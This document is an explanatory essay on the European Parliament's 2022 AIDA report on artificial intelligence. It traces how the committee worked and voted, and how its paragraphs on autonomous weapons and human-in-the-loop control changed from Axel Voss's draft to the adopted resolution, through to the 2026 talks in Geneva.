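# The European Parliament's AIDA Report of 2022 and Military AI

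## What was the AIDA committee, and what force does its report have?

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament. From September 2020 to March 2022, its 33 members examined what artificial intelligence would mean for the European economy and drew up recommendations, which Parliament adopted as a resolution on 3 May 2022. Most of the text is about investment, data, skills and regulation. Eleven of its 304 paragraphs deal with the military use of AI, and they include a call for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. The resolution is not legally binding. The weight of those eleven paragraphs depends largely on what sort of committee wrote them and on who decides about defence in the European Union.

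### A temporary committee with an economic brief

Parliament does most of its work in standing committees, each of which amends draft laws in a fixed field before the full Parliament votes. A special committee has fewer powers. Under Rule 207 of the rules of procedure then in force (European Parliament, 2020), Parliament may set one up at any time on a proposal from the Conference of Presidents, which is made up of Parliament's president and the chairs of the political groups. The committee may last no more than 12 months unless Parliament extends it, and it has no right to deliver opinions to other committees. It also cannot adopt legislative texts, as the press office noted in the European Parliament's *Parliament sets up special and inquiry committees and a permanent subcommittee*.

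Parliament created AIDA as part of a package of special committees. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees*, Klaus Welle, Parliament's secretary-general, and Antonio Tajani, a former president of Parliament, championed the idea after first considering a working group on digital issues. Manfred Weber, chair of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), took it up and pressed for a committee on cancer. The leaders of the three most powerful groups then agreed on three special committees, covering AI, cancer, and foreign interference and disinformation. The liberal group, Renew Europe, had hoped the AI committee would also cover digital business, but Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees* reports that it did not succeed.

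Parliament approved the AI committee in June 2020 by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020) gives the committee the first task of analysing the future impact of AI on the EU economy. It then lists thirteen areas, with defence tenth, between the environment and industry. The committee also had to examine what AI contributes to business value and growth, study the approach of countries outside the EU, and work out common medium- and long-term goals and the steps needed to reach them.

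Parliament therefore included defence as a part of the economy. The full decision, published in the Polish edition of the Official Journal as the European Parliament's *Powołanie komisji specjalnej ds. cyfryzacji i sztucznej inteligencji* (2021), contains nothing about weapons, armed forces or the laws of war. Its first recital bases the EU's powers over AI on eleven articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covering matters such as data protection, the internal market, industry and research. The decision does not cite the Treaty on European Union, which contains the articles on the common defence policy.

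Under the same decision, all of AIDA's recommendations were to go to the standing committees, which kept their existing powers and would follow up where necessary. AIDA could write about armed force, but the Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET) and its subcommittee on Security and Defence (SEDE) remained responsible for military questions.

The political groups chose AIDA's members, with seats in proportion to each group's size, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The names of the MEPs who will sit on the European Parliament's new committees*. At the first meeting, on 23 September 2020, the members elected the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache as chair by acclamation. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* lists his priorities as AI that serves citizens' wellbeing, "AI diplomacy" with partners who share European values, and a long-term strategic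 plan. He did not mention the military. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the EPP group, became rapporteur, the member who drafts the report and steers it to the vote. The committee did have members with defence experience, including Riho Terras, a former commander of the Estonian armed forces, and Radosław Sikorski and Sven Mikser, former defence ministers of Poland and Estonia.

Much of the committee's work consisted of public hearings and background papers. Between February and June 2021 it produced six working papers, on health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market, which became the case studies in the final report. The external policy paper dates from March 2021, when AIDA also held a joint hearing with the foreign-policy side of Parliament. Parliament extended the committee's term by six months that same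 March, as Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021) reported. The extended term of eighteen months, counted from the first meeting, ended on 23 March 2022, and AIDA held its final vote the day before.

### From draft to resolution

Voss's draft, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is dated 2 November 2021 and has 37 pages. He presented it to the committee on 9 November, the day after a meeting with members of national parliaments. The other members then proposed amendments, which are numbered up to 1,108 in one batch, the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021). The committee was to debate the amendments on 13 January 2022, according to IEU Monitoring, a news service on EU affairs. On 22 March it adopted the amended text by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and on 5 April it tabled the result for the whole Parliament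 as the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which has 65 pages. The plenary debated the report on the morning of 3 May and adopted it that afternoon by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

People often confuse the March report with the May resolution. The committee's report consists mainly of a "motion for a resolution", a text that the committee proposes for Parliament to adopt. The motion opens with the words "The European Parliament" and is written as if the whole house were speaking, although only 33 members had voted on it at that point. *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (Pingen, 2022) distinguished the two steps, noting in April that the report contained a motion on which the plenary still had to vote. The two texts are easier to confuse in Parliament's online database, where a summary of the committee's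 text from 5 April and a summary of the resolution from 3 May appear under the same title, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (European Parliament, 2022).

Only the May resolution, P9_TA(2022)0140, is a position of the European Parliament. The plenary voted on amendments before the final vote, so a sentence in the April document can be quoted as Parliament's own only if it is also in the adopted version.

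The political groups divided in much the same way in the committee and plenary votes. The committee figures below come from the roll call that the European Parliament printed at the end of the tabled report. The plenary figures come from *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, a page on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles Parliament's voting records.

| Political group | Committee, 22 March 2022 (for / against / abstained) | Plenary, 3 May 2022 (for / against / abstained) |
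|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 155 / 0 / 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 6 / 0 / 0 | 132 / 0 / 1 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 5 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 1 / 0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 3 / 0 / 0 | 63 / 0 / 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists, ECR (right) | 0 / 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 / 51 |
| Identity and Democracy, ID (far right) | 0 / 0 / 3 | 22 / 2 / 34 |
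| The Left | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 26 / 8 |
| Members outside any group | 2 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 5 / 6 |
| Total | 25 / 2 / 6 | 495 / 34 / 102 |

The two votes against in committee came from Sandra Pereira and Pernando Barrena Arza of The Left. The roll call records positions without reasons, so it does not show whether they objected to the passages on military research, as one might suspect of members of a far-left group. Both spoke in the plenary debate, but the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) list their names without summarising their speeches.

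The groups that voted in favour hardly mentioned weapons when explaining their votes, according to the statements that IEU Monitoring (2022) reprinted that day. The Socialists and Democrats focused on surveillance and workers' rights. Renew listed an "EU Cyber Defence Agency" among the report's aims, whereas paragraph 284 of the tabled text suggests strengthening cybersecurity within the existing European Defence Agency. Tudorache cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then ten weeks old, as proof that the struggle between authoritarianism and democracy was growing deadlier. Because there was a single final vote on all 304 paragraphs, the majority of 495 is good evidence that members supported the report as a whole, but rather poor evidence of what they thought about any eleven paragraphs.

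### Where the military paragraphs sit

The report has five chapters. The first is a short introduction. The second contains six case studies, one for each working paper, in which the members set out the opportunities, risks and obstacles in a field. The third compares the EU with the United States and China on regulation, market position and investment. The fourth and longest is a roadmap to 2030, with recommendations under seven headings, from the regulatory framework to security. The fifth is a conclusion titled "an urgent call for action!"

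Military matters turn up in three of these places:

- Paragraphs 51 to 53 belong to the case study on external policy and security, which runs from paragraph 46 to paragraph 59. They describe the dangers and advantages of AI in war. Around them are paragraphs on technical standards, disinformation and the protection of power grids and hospitals.
- Paragraphs 287 to 293 form the section "Military use of AI", the last part of the last heading of the roadmap, after law enforcement, cybersecurity and cyber defence. These are the recommendations proper.
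- Paragraph 303, the last before the formal closing line, is a reminder that the EU's AI strategy should not overlook military and security concerns.

The military part therefore makes up under four per cent of the paragraphs, and it comes late each time. Voss's explanatory statement at the back of the report also leaves military and security aspects to its final paragraph. A reader who reads only the roadmap will find the demands but miss the description of the risks, which comes more than two hundred paragraphs earlier.

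### What the resolution can do, and who decides on defence

AIDA's text is an own-initiative report, meaning Parliament wrote it without a legislative proposal to consider. When the plenary adopts such a report, it becomes a resolution, a formal statement of what Parliament thinks and wants. It creates no rights or duties, and no court can enforce it. Its only instruction, in paragraph 304, is for Parliament's president to forward the text to the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, and to the Commission, the EU's executive. AIDA did not use the stronger procedure, a report in which Parliament formally requests a legislative proposal and the Commission must give its reasons if it declines.

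Members can still cite a resolution in later negotiations, and the Commission learns from it what a majority is likely to accept. The obvious law for the AIDA report to influence was the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which two standing committees were already discussing in May 2022. Parliament announced that the report would feed into that work, and Tudorache was one of the law's rapporteurs. The EPP Group later wrote, in a booklet celebrating its own part in the committee, that AIDA's roadmap "strongly shaped" Parliament's stances on AI. That may well be true of the civilian chapters, but it can hardly be true of the military ones, because the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes.

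That gap exists because the treaties leave defence mostly to national governments. Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU has a common security and defence policy, but the governments decide it in the Council, generally by unanimity, and the treaty allows no legislative acts in this field. The EU's foreign policy chief must consult Parliament on the main choices, and members may ask questions and make recommendations. They have no vote on which weapons a national army buys or how it uses them.

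Parliament does have power over some defence funding. The European Defence Fund, an EU budget programme that has paid for joint defence research and development since 2021, is based on treaty articles about industry and research. Parliament therefore passed the fund's founding regulation together with the Council, and it votes on the EU budget every year. When AIDA's members write about the fund, they are addressing a subject on which Parliament has a real say.

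This division of powers shows in whom the European Parliament addresses in the seven paragraphs on military use. It wants the member states to keep training their soldiers in digital skills (paragraph 291), calls on the Council for a joint position on autonomous weapons (paragraph 292), and addresses the NATO allies (paragraph 293). None of the seven contains a request to the Commission, which receives many requests elsewhere in the roadmap. Parliament also notes that talks on autonomous weapons take place in a UN body, the Group of Governmental Experts, where EU states have their own seats. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

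### The vocabulary of human control

Lethal autonomous weapons systems, the subject of those talks, are weapons that select and attack targets without a human making that decision. States have not agreed on a more exact definition. Much of the argument is about how closely a person must be involved in the decision, and people in the field describe this with three expressions containing the word "loop".

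When a drone has picked out a vehicle as a target, the human is *in the loop* if the drone cannot fire until an operator approves that particular attack. The human is *on the loop* if the drone will fire by itself unless the operator, who is watching, stops it in time. Humans are *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene once the drone is on its way. The difference between the first two is important because, if the operator is distracted or overwhelmed, a drone with a human in the loop holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots.

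In paragraph 292, Parliament chooses the strictest of the three and asks that human beings "remain in the loop" for every lethal AI weapon. It sets "meaningful human oversight and control" as the standard for such weapons, and explains this as people staying in the loop and therefore bearing the final responsibility for choosing a target and taking lethal action. The paragraph does not specify what an operator must know, or how much time the operator must have, for that control to count as meaningful.

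## What does the report say about autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI?

The European Parliament (2022) wants a human to approve every lethal attack that involves AI. It also wants European armies to use more AI and European companies to develop it. Both aims appear in the military paragraphs of the text tabled for the plenary vote.

### The risks and benefits of AI in war

In paragraph 51, Parliament warns that AI in military command centres or missile launch facilities "could escalate an automated reciprocal conflict", especially where its developers built in no explicit control procedures and nobody oversees its use. The report gives no example, but one country's software might detect a military exercise near the border and put its own launchers on alert, and the other country's software might detect the alert and respond in kind. Both countries would then be several steps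 closer to war before an officer had read the first message. Parliament describes a similar problem in finance in paragraph 68, where trading algorithms that run without human interaction have amplified market swings. The emphasis on bad design and improper use is perhaps too reassuring, since both military systems in this example could be working as their builders intended. The recommendations later in the report contain nothing specific about launch facilities.

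In paragraph 52, Parliament describes AI as a "game changer" in military operations. It expects better analysis of data, more accurate targeting, more efficient logistics and less physical risk to civilians and to a country's own troops. It also cautions that AI could lower the threshold for using force and so lead to more conflicts. Parliament does not explain the connection, but presumably a government that expects few of its own soldiers to die has less reason to avoid using force.

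In the same paragraph, Parliament makes the legal case for human control. It states that machines cannot make human-like decisions involving three principles of the laws of war: distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction requires soldiers to tell fighters from civilians, proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and precaution requires feasible steps to spare civilians. Parliament adds that humans must remain accountable for decisions over life and death. If software became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, that would weaken the first argument but not the second.

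In paragraph 53, Parliament expresses concern about research "in some countries" on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and observes that such weapons are already in use in military conflicts. It names no country, weapon or war. The claim that these weapons were already in use was disputed in 2022, but by September 2026 an AFP report, published by Geo News as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), stated it as fact. Parliament also notes that it has repeatedly called for an international ban on developing, producing and using lethal autonomous weapons.

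In paragraph 57, Parliament warns that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias, and may lose the chance to practise their own skills. It also notes that keeping a human in the loop as a corrective is "not feasible in all cases". It proposes safety by design and meaningful oversight by people with proper training. The paragraph covers high-risk AI in general and does not mention weapons, but its place in the security chapter suggests that it is relevant to them.

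The report also covers hybrid warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open war, such as election manipulation, deepfakes and attacks on power grids (paragraphs 54 to 56). Its recommendations on cyber defence (283 to 285) are less cautious than those on weapons. Parliament urges member states to name the governments behind cyberattacks, and it accepts that AI-powered cyber defence works better with "some offensive means and measures", provided their use is legal. It also wants AI systems to help respond quickly to attacks. These three paragraphs do not require a human in the loop, although Parliament fears fast automated responses in paragraph 51.

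### Human control, a treaty and NATO

The recommendations on military use begin with the general rule, in paragraph 287, that any military AI must be under strict human control and oversight and that its use must respect human rights and humanitarian law. Parliament also wants the EU to work with "like-minded partners" on an international framework for the secure research, development and use of AI-assisted weapons, so it clearly expects such weapons to exist. In paragraph 288, it adds that military and national security uses should be kept strictly apart from civilian ones.

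In paragraph 292, Parliament calls on the Council to adopt a joint position that ensures meaningful human control over the "critical function" of autonomous weapons, a term that in this debate usually means selecting and attacking targets. It also insists on international negotiations for a legally binding agreement that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and include the requirement to keep a human in the loop.

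In paragraph 293, Parliament calls for closer cooperation with NATO on cyber defence and asks the NATO allies to support multilateral efforts to regulate military AI. The allies include the United States, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would have limited effect without it.

### Training, research and the European Defence Fund

Three paragraphs promote military AI. In paragraph 289, Parliament welcomes the Strategic Compass, the EU's defence strategy, for the ambition it should bring to AI. The tabled text still calls the strategy "future", although EU governments had approved it on 21 March 2022, the day before the committee's vote. Parliament also expects investment in new technologies to increase through two existing schemes, the European Defence Fund and Permanent Structured Cooperation, a framework in which groups of member states run joint defence projects. Paragraph 290 says the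 EU should consider AI a crucial component of its technological sovereignty, roughly its ability to develop key technologies without depending on others.

Paragraph 291 says member states should keep training soldiers to use AI in "control, operational and communication systems". It also says the European Defence Fund should support cross-border research on military AI, new defence technologies and secure data centres. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which established the fund, now provides €9.45 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third of it for research and two thirds for development.

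In the same paragraph, Parliament welcomes the fund's approach to lethal autonomous weapons and cites Article 10(6) of the regulation, which, unlike the resolution, is binding law. The article denies support to any product or technology that international law prohibits, and to the development of lethal autonomous weapons that offer no "possibility for meaningful human control" over the "selection and engagement decisions" in attacks on people. The fund may still pay for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

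The refusal therefore applies only to weapons that attack people and leave no possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of target and the attack. It does not cover weapons that attack radar stations or empty vehicles, and it is unclear whether it covers anti-tank weapons, since tanks have crews. On a literal reading of "possibility", a weapon with a fully automatic mode could also qualify for EU money if the operator is able to choose another mode. The article withholds only EU money, so a government can still develop an excluded weapon with its own.

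Parliament originally wanted a broader rule. According to *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for the disarmament organisation Article 36, the Commission's proposal mentioned autonomy only in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law. Parliament added a rule to the law itself. Its first version covered weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", whether or not the targets were human. The final wording limited the rule to human targets and added the defensive exceptions. All 27 governments voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks.

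The regulation does not define the term either. In practice, its meaning depends on an ethics check. Applicants assess their own projects, then the Commission screens them with independent experts and must reject any that are ethically unacceptable. Turek reports that the guidelines include questions about which functions of a weapon will be autonomous, whether AI could make it indiscriminate, and how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of a decision. She recommends that the fund's officials explain in international talks how they apply the check. This would be useful because they may have more practical experience of it than most diplomats.

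New weapons' eligibility for the fund is also subject to developments in international law, according to a recital of the regulation reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*. If a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons came into force for the EU's members, the first part of Article 10(6) should exclude those weapons from funding without any amendment to the regulation.

### Are the demands consistent?

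Parliament uses three terms, without defining them, for the weapons it wants to restrict: "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in paragraph 53, and "fully autonomous weapons systems" and "all lethal AI weapons" in paragraph 292.

Taken literally, the ban recalled in paragraph 53 covers every lethal autonomous weapon. Parliament's 2018 resolution, which Turek quotes, asked only for a ban on those that enable strikes "without meaningful human control". Leaving out that condition matters because the joint position in paragraph 292 is supposed to ensure human control over autonomous weapons, which would be unnecessary if all these weapons were illegal.

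The simplest fix is to read the missing words back into paragraph 53. On that reading, Parliament wants to ban weapons that no human controls and regulate the rest. But its demand for a human in the loop would probably outlaw more weapons than the ban itself. A weapon with a human on the loop is not fully autonomous in the usual sense, but a treaty on Parliament's terms would still forbid it because nobody approves its attacks.

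Paragraph 57 seems to contradict this clause, since Parliament accepts there that a human in the loop is not always feasible. Parliament could reply that if no human can approve an attack in time, the military must do without the weapon. That would be coherent, but it could rule out automatic defences that navies have used for decades, and Parliament does not discuss this drawback.

Automation bias is a harder problem. An operator who trusts the software more than their own judgement may approve whatever appears on the screen. This operator satisfies paragraph 292 by being in the loop but has very little control. Experts disagree about what more meaningful control should require, and Parliament does not take a side.

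### Three weapons as a test

The differences between the texts are clearer when we apply the texts to particular weapons. The last column does not include the ethics check, which any project would also have to pass.

| Weapon | Ban recalled in paragraph 53 | Human in the loop under paragraph 292 | EU funding under Article 10(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | Unclear | Fails, if it is a "lethal AI weapon" | Possible |
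| Loitering munition whose operator can only abort | Banned on a literal reading | Fails | Possible if it attacks equipment, doubtful if it attacks people |
| System that proposes targets for a human to approve | Not banned | Passes | Possible |

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds. The ship's gun therefore detects and shoots at it automatically, and the crew can at most switch the gun off. This makes the gun autonomous, but whether it is "lethal" depends on the definition, because it could kill someone but its intended target has nobody on board. If it does count as lethal, paragraph 53 bans it. It also fails the test in paragraph 292, unless the navy can show that it follows fixed rules and does not use AI. Article 10(6) does not exclude the gun, because it does not strike humans and is in any case a defensive countermeasure.

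A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If the operator can only abort the attack, the human is on the loop. The munition selects and attacks without a human decision, so it falls under the ban recalled in paragraph 53. That ban makes no exception for meaningful human control, even if the abort button could be said to provide it. The munition also does not meet the requirements of paragraph 292, because nobody approves the attack. The fund could still pay for it if it attacks only radar stations. If it attacks soldiers, the Commission would have to decide whether the ability to abort counts as control over both "selection" and "engagement". Being able to abort gives the operator some control over the attack but hardly any over the choice of target.

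The system that proposes targets passes all three tests, because a human makes the final decision. But if it proposes 100 targets an hour, the operator has only 36 seconds to check each one. Parliament insists in paragraph 53 that AI must never replace human decision-making on distinction, proportionality and precaution. A hurried approval might breach that principle and would still pass the in-the-loop test.

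Rather oddly, Parliament's strictest rule is most likely to apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, while it permits a system that could help kill many people after a brief check.

### What had become of the two demands by December 2026?

The Council does not appear to have adopted the joint position. It could do so by a decision under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union, which would require member states to align their national policies with the position. Instead, the EU has common language for UN meetings. In a working paper for the weapons convention, the European Union (2025) emphasised "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and supported a "two-tier approach", in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In a statement to the UN that year, the European Union referred only to the "possible prohibition and regulation" of such weapons.

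This standard is looser than Parliament's. If the right amount of control depends on context, a ship's gun in automatic mode may well be acceptable, and so may some weapons with a human on the loop. The governments' agreement is also limited. *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, finds a shared EU position on human control but no unified European approach.

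The treaty has made a little more progress. The UN expert group's mandate for 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. The result therefore did not have to be a treaty. On 5 September, the 128 states in the talks agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, Geo News reported. The definition is not binding, but it gave the states a common starting point, which they had lacked when Parliament voted in 2022. Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of groups campaigning for a treaty, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

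In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a report by the campaign Stop Killer Robots. A single country cannot block a vote in the Assembly, but such resolutions do not bind states. The decision on negotiations lay with the review conference of the weapons convention, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November.

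The EU's role at the conference was in dispute before the conference began. The EU attends as an observer, and *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers speaking. A joint position from the Council would not remove this weakness, although each of the 27 governments could present that position from its own seat.

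Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. He blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but by his account the last objections came from Russia.

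Parliament had asked for negotiations on a binding instrument that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The states agreed to develop new rules within two years, but they did not call the process a negotiation, did not commit to a prohibition and left open whether the rules would be binding. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The American opposition also means that Parliament's appeal to the NATO allies did not persuade the most powerful of them. Because the convention works by consensus, any of its 128 parties can block the next step, and some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside it.

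## How did geopolitical competition shape the report, and what changed before adoption?

Axel Voss's draft focused on competition with China and the United States. The committee kept his argument but removed most of the alarmed language. It also turned his short plea for military freedom into a set of demands about human control. Voss himself had written more of those demands than the official draft suggests.

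### The argument about rivalry

The European Parliament argues in the report's introduction, and again in its conclusion, that AI will bring wealth and power to the countries that lead in it and could affect the "geopolitical power status" of entire countries (paragraph 2). It says that Europe has fallen behind the United States and China (paragraph 3). It warns that if Europe does not act quickly, it will have to follow rules and standards set by others (paragraph 6), some of whom are not democracies (paragraph 294).

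Standards matter in this argument because they can tie a buyer to a supplier. A city that buys surveillance cameras built to a Chinese standard may later find that only Chinese software works well with them, and that the software comes with functions a European court would forbid.

The main evidence for Europe's lag is in paragraphs 111 and 112. Parliament puts equity investment in AI and blockchain at €25 billion a year. The United States and China account for more than 80 per cent of this, and the EU for 7 per cent, or about €1.75 billion. In 2019, venture capital and private equity came to €12.6 billion in the United States, €4.9 billion in China and €2.8 billion in the EU. Parliament's 2018 data put public investment at €1 billion a year in the EU, €5.1 billion in the United States and up to €6.8 billion in China.

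The EU trails on all these measures, but by varying margins. Its share of the three-way total for venture capital and private equity is about 14 per cent, twice its share of equity investment. Paragraph 112 also contains an estimate that the EU invested between €7.9 and €9 billion in AI in 2019, 39 per cent more than the year before. That implies roughly €6 billion in 2018 rather than €1 billion, so the estimate presumably includes private money. Voss's draft had put European venture capital and private equity at only €1.2 billion, a tenth of the American figure. In the committee's newer numbers, the American figure was less than five times the European one.

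All these figures describe the civilian economy, which is a more serious weakness for the military paragraphs. The report does not compare the three powers' defence budgets, weapons or military research, so it contains no evidence of a lag there, though one may well exist.

The only military point in the comparison concerns China. In paragraph 101, Parliament states that President Xi Jinping stressed as early as 2013 that AI offered a chance to "relaunch" the country's military power. It then cites two Chinese plans, from 2015 and 2017, that aimed for global leadership in AI by 2030.

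Parliament notes that China has standards and cooperation agreements with 52 countries under the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment abroad, and warns that several of the standards conflict with human rights (paragraph 50). It also accuses China of exporting its surveillance practices, social scoring and censorship through AI partnerships (paragraph 102).

Parliament responds by proposing cooperation among "like-minded" democracies. It wants a technology alliance based on shared values (paragraph 265) and a transatlantic working group on AI (paragraph 266), and hopes the EU's AI law will become a model for others (paragraph 49). Parliament therefore sees the United States as both a rival to catch up with and the EU's most important partner.

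This remedy works better for technical standards than for weapons. Democracies can agree on a common data format without China, but an agreement on autonomous weapons without China and Russia would not bind the states that most worried Voss. Parliament also asks for a UN treaty, which would address this problem if those states joined. But at the Geneva conference in November 2026, the United States opposed binding rules too.

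### From "fight for survival" to "competition"

The table compares the official draft with the text that the committee sent to the plenary. Paragraph numbers are in brackets.

| Subject | European Parliament, draft of November 2021 | European Parliament, text tabled in April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The contest | A "fight for survival"; the EU could become a "digital colony of China, the US and other states" (6) | A "global competition for tech leadership"; the EU could have to follow others' rules (6) |
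| Shift of power | Possibly "away from the Western world" (2) | Could affect the status of "entire countries" (2) |
| Global agreement on responsible AI | Unlikely, because the stakes are too high for the most powerful nations (36) | The EU is pushing for one, and it is "of paramount importance" (46) |
| AI's effect on war | Could rival that of nuclear weapons (38) | No comparison with nuclear weapons; particular risk from AI without control procedures or oversight (51) |
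| Military advantages | Fewer casualties on one's own side, faster response (39) | Fewer casualties on one's own side and among civilians, better targeting and logistics; also a warning about a lower threshold for force (52) |
| Who is developing the weapons | "Countries such as Russia and China" (40) | "Some countries" (53) |
| Cyber defence | The EU should consider AI counter-strikes with NATO against repeat offenders (153) | "Some offensive means" make defence more effective, if they are legal (283) |
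| Heading of the security chapter | "Security and military deterrence" | "Security" |
| Recommendations on military AI | One paragraph, on exemption from civilian AI law (154) | Seven paragraphs, beginning with strict human control (287 to 293) |

Some of these changes affect only the tone. The committee still concluded that the EU was far from competitive, and it kept the urgent heading of the final chapter. The press release on the committee vote, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2022), again used the word "race", which the committee had replaced with "competition" in the passages on rivalry.

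The committee also made changes of substance. It deleted a shorter response time from what Voss had listed among the main advantages of military AI. Speed is also the strongest reason to remove people from decisions, so the deletion made the list easier to reconcile with keeping a human in the loop. The committee also dropped Voss's warnings that armed groups could soon turn cheap drones into autonomous weapons (paragraph 40) and that swarms of armed microdrones could kill chosen individuals (paragraph 77). The final text is vaguer without these warnings, which described some of the most concrete dangers in the draft.

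Voss expected the most powerful nations to refuse even minimum standards for AI. The committee replaced this forecast in the passage on a global agreement with a statement of what the EU was trying to achieve. The outcome in Geneva has so far supported his pessimism about weapons.

The committee also changed the list of earlier documents on which the report draws. Voss's draft cited Parliament's 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons but not its January 2021 resolution, which demanded meaningful human control over military AI. The tabled text cites both. The date of the newer resolution is unlikely to explain why Voss left it out, since Parliament had passed it more than nine months before his draft.

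### The paragraphs that did not fit

The comparison above makes Voss seem less interested in controlling weapons than he was. Parliament limits the length of draft reports, and he explained in his official draft that he had left out many recommendations for this reason. He published the full version on his website, with the missing passages in yellow, and promised to table them as amendments on 6 December 2021.

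This unabridged draft, which carries the European Parliament letterhead, has five paragraphs on the military use of AI. In them, Voss proposed:

- exempting military AI from civilian law, as in the official draft;
- treating AI as a crucial part of Europe's strategic autonomy, because armies that did without it would be less secure and less able to operate with American forces;
- training soldiers to use "lethal defensive AI weapons with a human in the loop or on the loop";
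- combining soft law, meaning non-binding rules, with a binding treaty to address "lethal offensive AI weapons with no human oversight";
- using NATO to deter other countries from using such offensive weapons, and sanctioning countries that stayed outside the treaty and continued to develop them.

Five of the seven paragraphs in the tabled text correspond to these proposals. The committee added the general rule on human control (287) and the paragraph on the Strategic Compass (289). It rewrote the other five, in some places changing only a few words. It replaced "strategic autonomy" with "technological sovereignty". It kept the sentence on training almost unchanged but removed the mention of lethal defensive weapons. The text still mentions NATO, but the allies' task is now to support regulation.

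The most important edit is in the paragraph on the treaty. Voss had written that all lethal AI weapons must be under meaningful human control, "meaning that human beings remain either in the loop or on the loop". The committee deleted the "on the loop" option but kept most of his sentence, which became Parliament's strictest demand on weapons.

The deletion matters in practice because Voss's version would allow both the automatic ship's gun and the loitering munition that have difficulty satisfying paragraph 292, provided that an operator could stop them in time. Voss had also provided for defensive weapons, which gave soldiers a reason to have such guns. The committee removed that provision without discussing missile defence, which explains why its rule is so strict about a weapon that few people want to ban.

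Voss's own approach had a different problem because it relied on distinguishing offensive from defensive weapons, which depends heavily on how an army uses them. For example, a drone that protects a border can usually also fly across it. His treaty paragraph reduces the difficulty by requiring human control over all lethal AI weapons, but the proposals on deterrence and sanctions apply only to offensive ones, so a government facing sanctions would call its weapons defensive.

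In the unabridged draft, Voss also proposed a new "EU Cyber Defence Agency" with executive powers. The committee dropped the proposal, but Renew's statement after the plenary vote still mentioned the agency, apparently repeating his idea.

### Who changed the text?

Members tabled at least 1,384 amendments to a draft of 165 paragraphs. The European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021) is the Swedish version of the batch in which the amendments to paragraph 140 and beyond begin, and it names the members who proposed each amendment. The names only partly show who prevailed, because the groups' negotiators usually merge rival amendments into compromises that do not show who insisted on which words.

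In *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, Bertuzzi (2022) reports that progressive groups criticised Voss for concentrating on international competition, and that "significant redrafting" followed. Left-to-centre members also insisted on removing his calls to reform the EU's data protection law. Bertuzzi mentions that the warning about becoming a "digital colony" of China was removed, but the draft had also named the United States in that warning.

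Bertuzzi does not say who rewrote the military paragraphs. The same groups probably did, since they had the motive and the votes. The EPP supplied only 9 of the 25 votes in favour, so Voss could not have won a majority with a chapter on deterrence that those groups disliked.

The Left voted against the report but may still have had some influence on it. Its first proposal in the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2021) was to add Article 16, on data protection, to the treaty articles listed at the top of the text. The tabled version includes that article, although other groups may also have asked for it.

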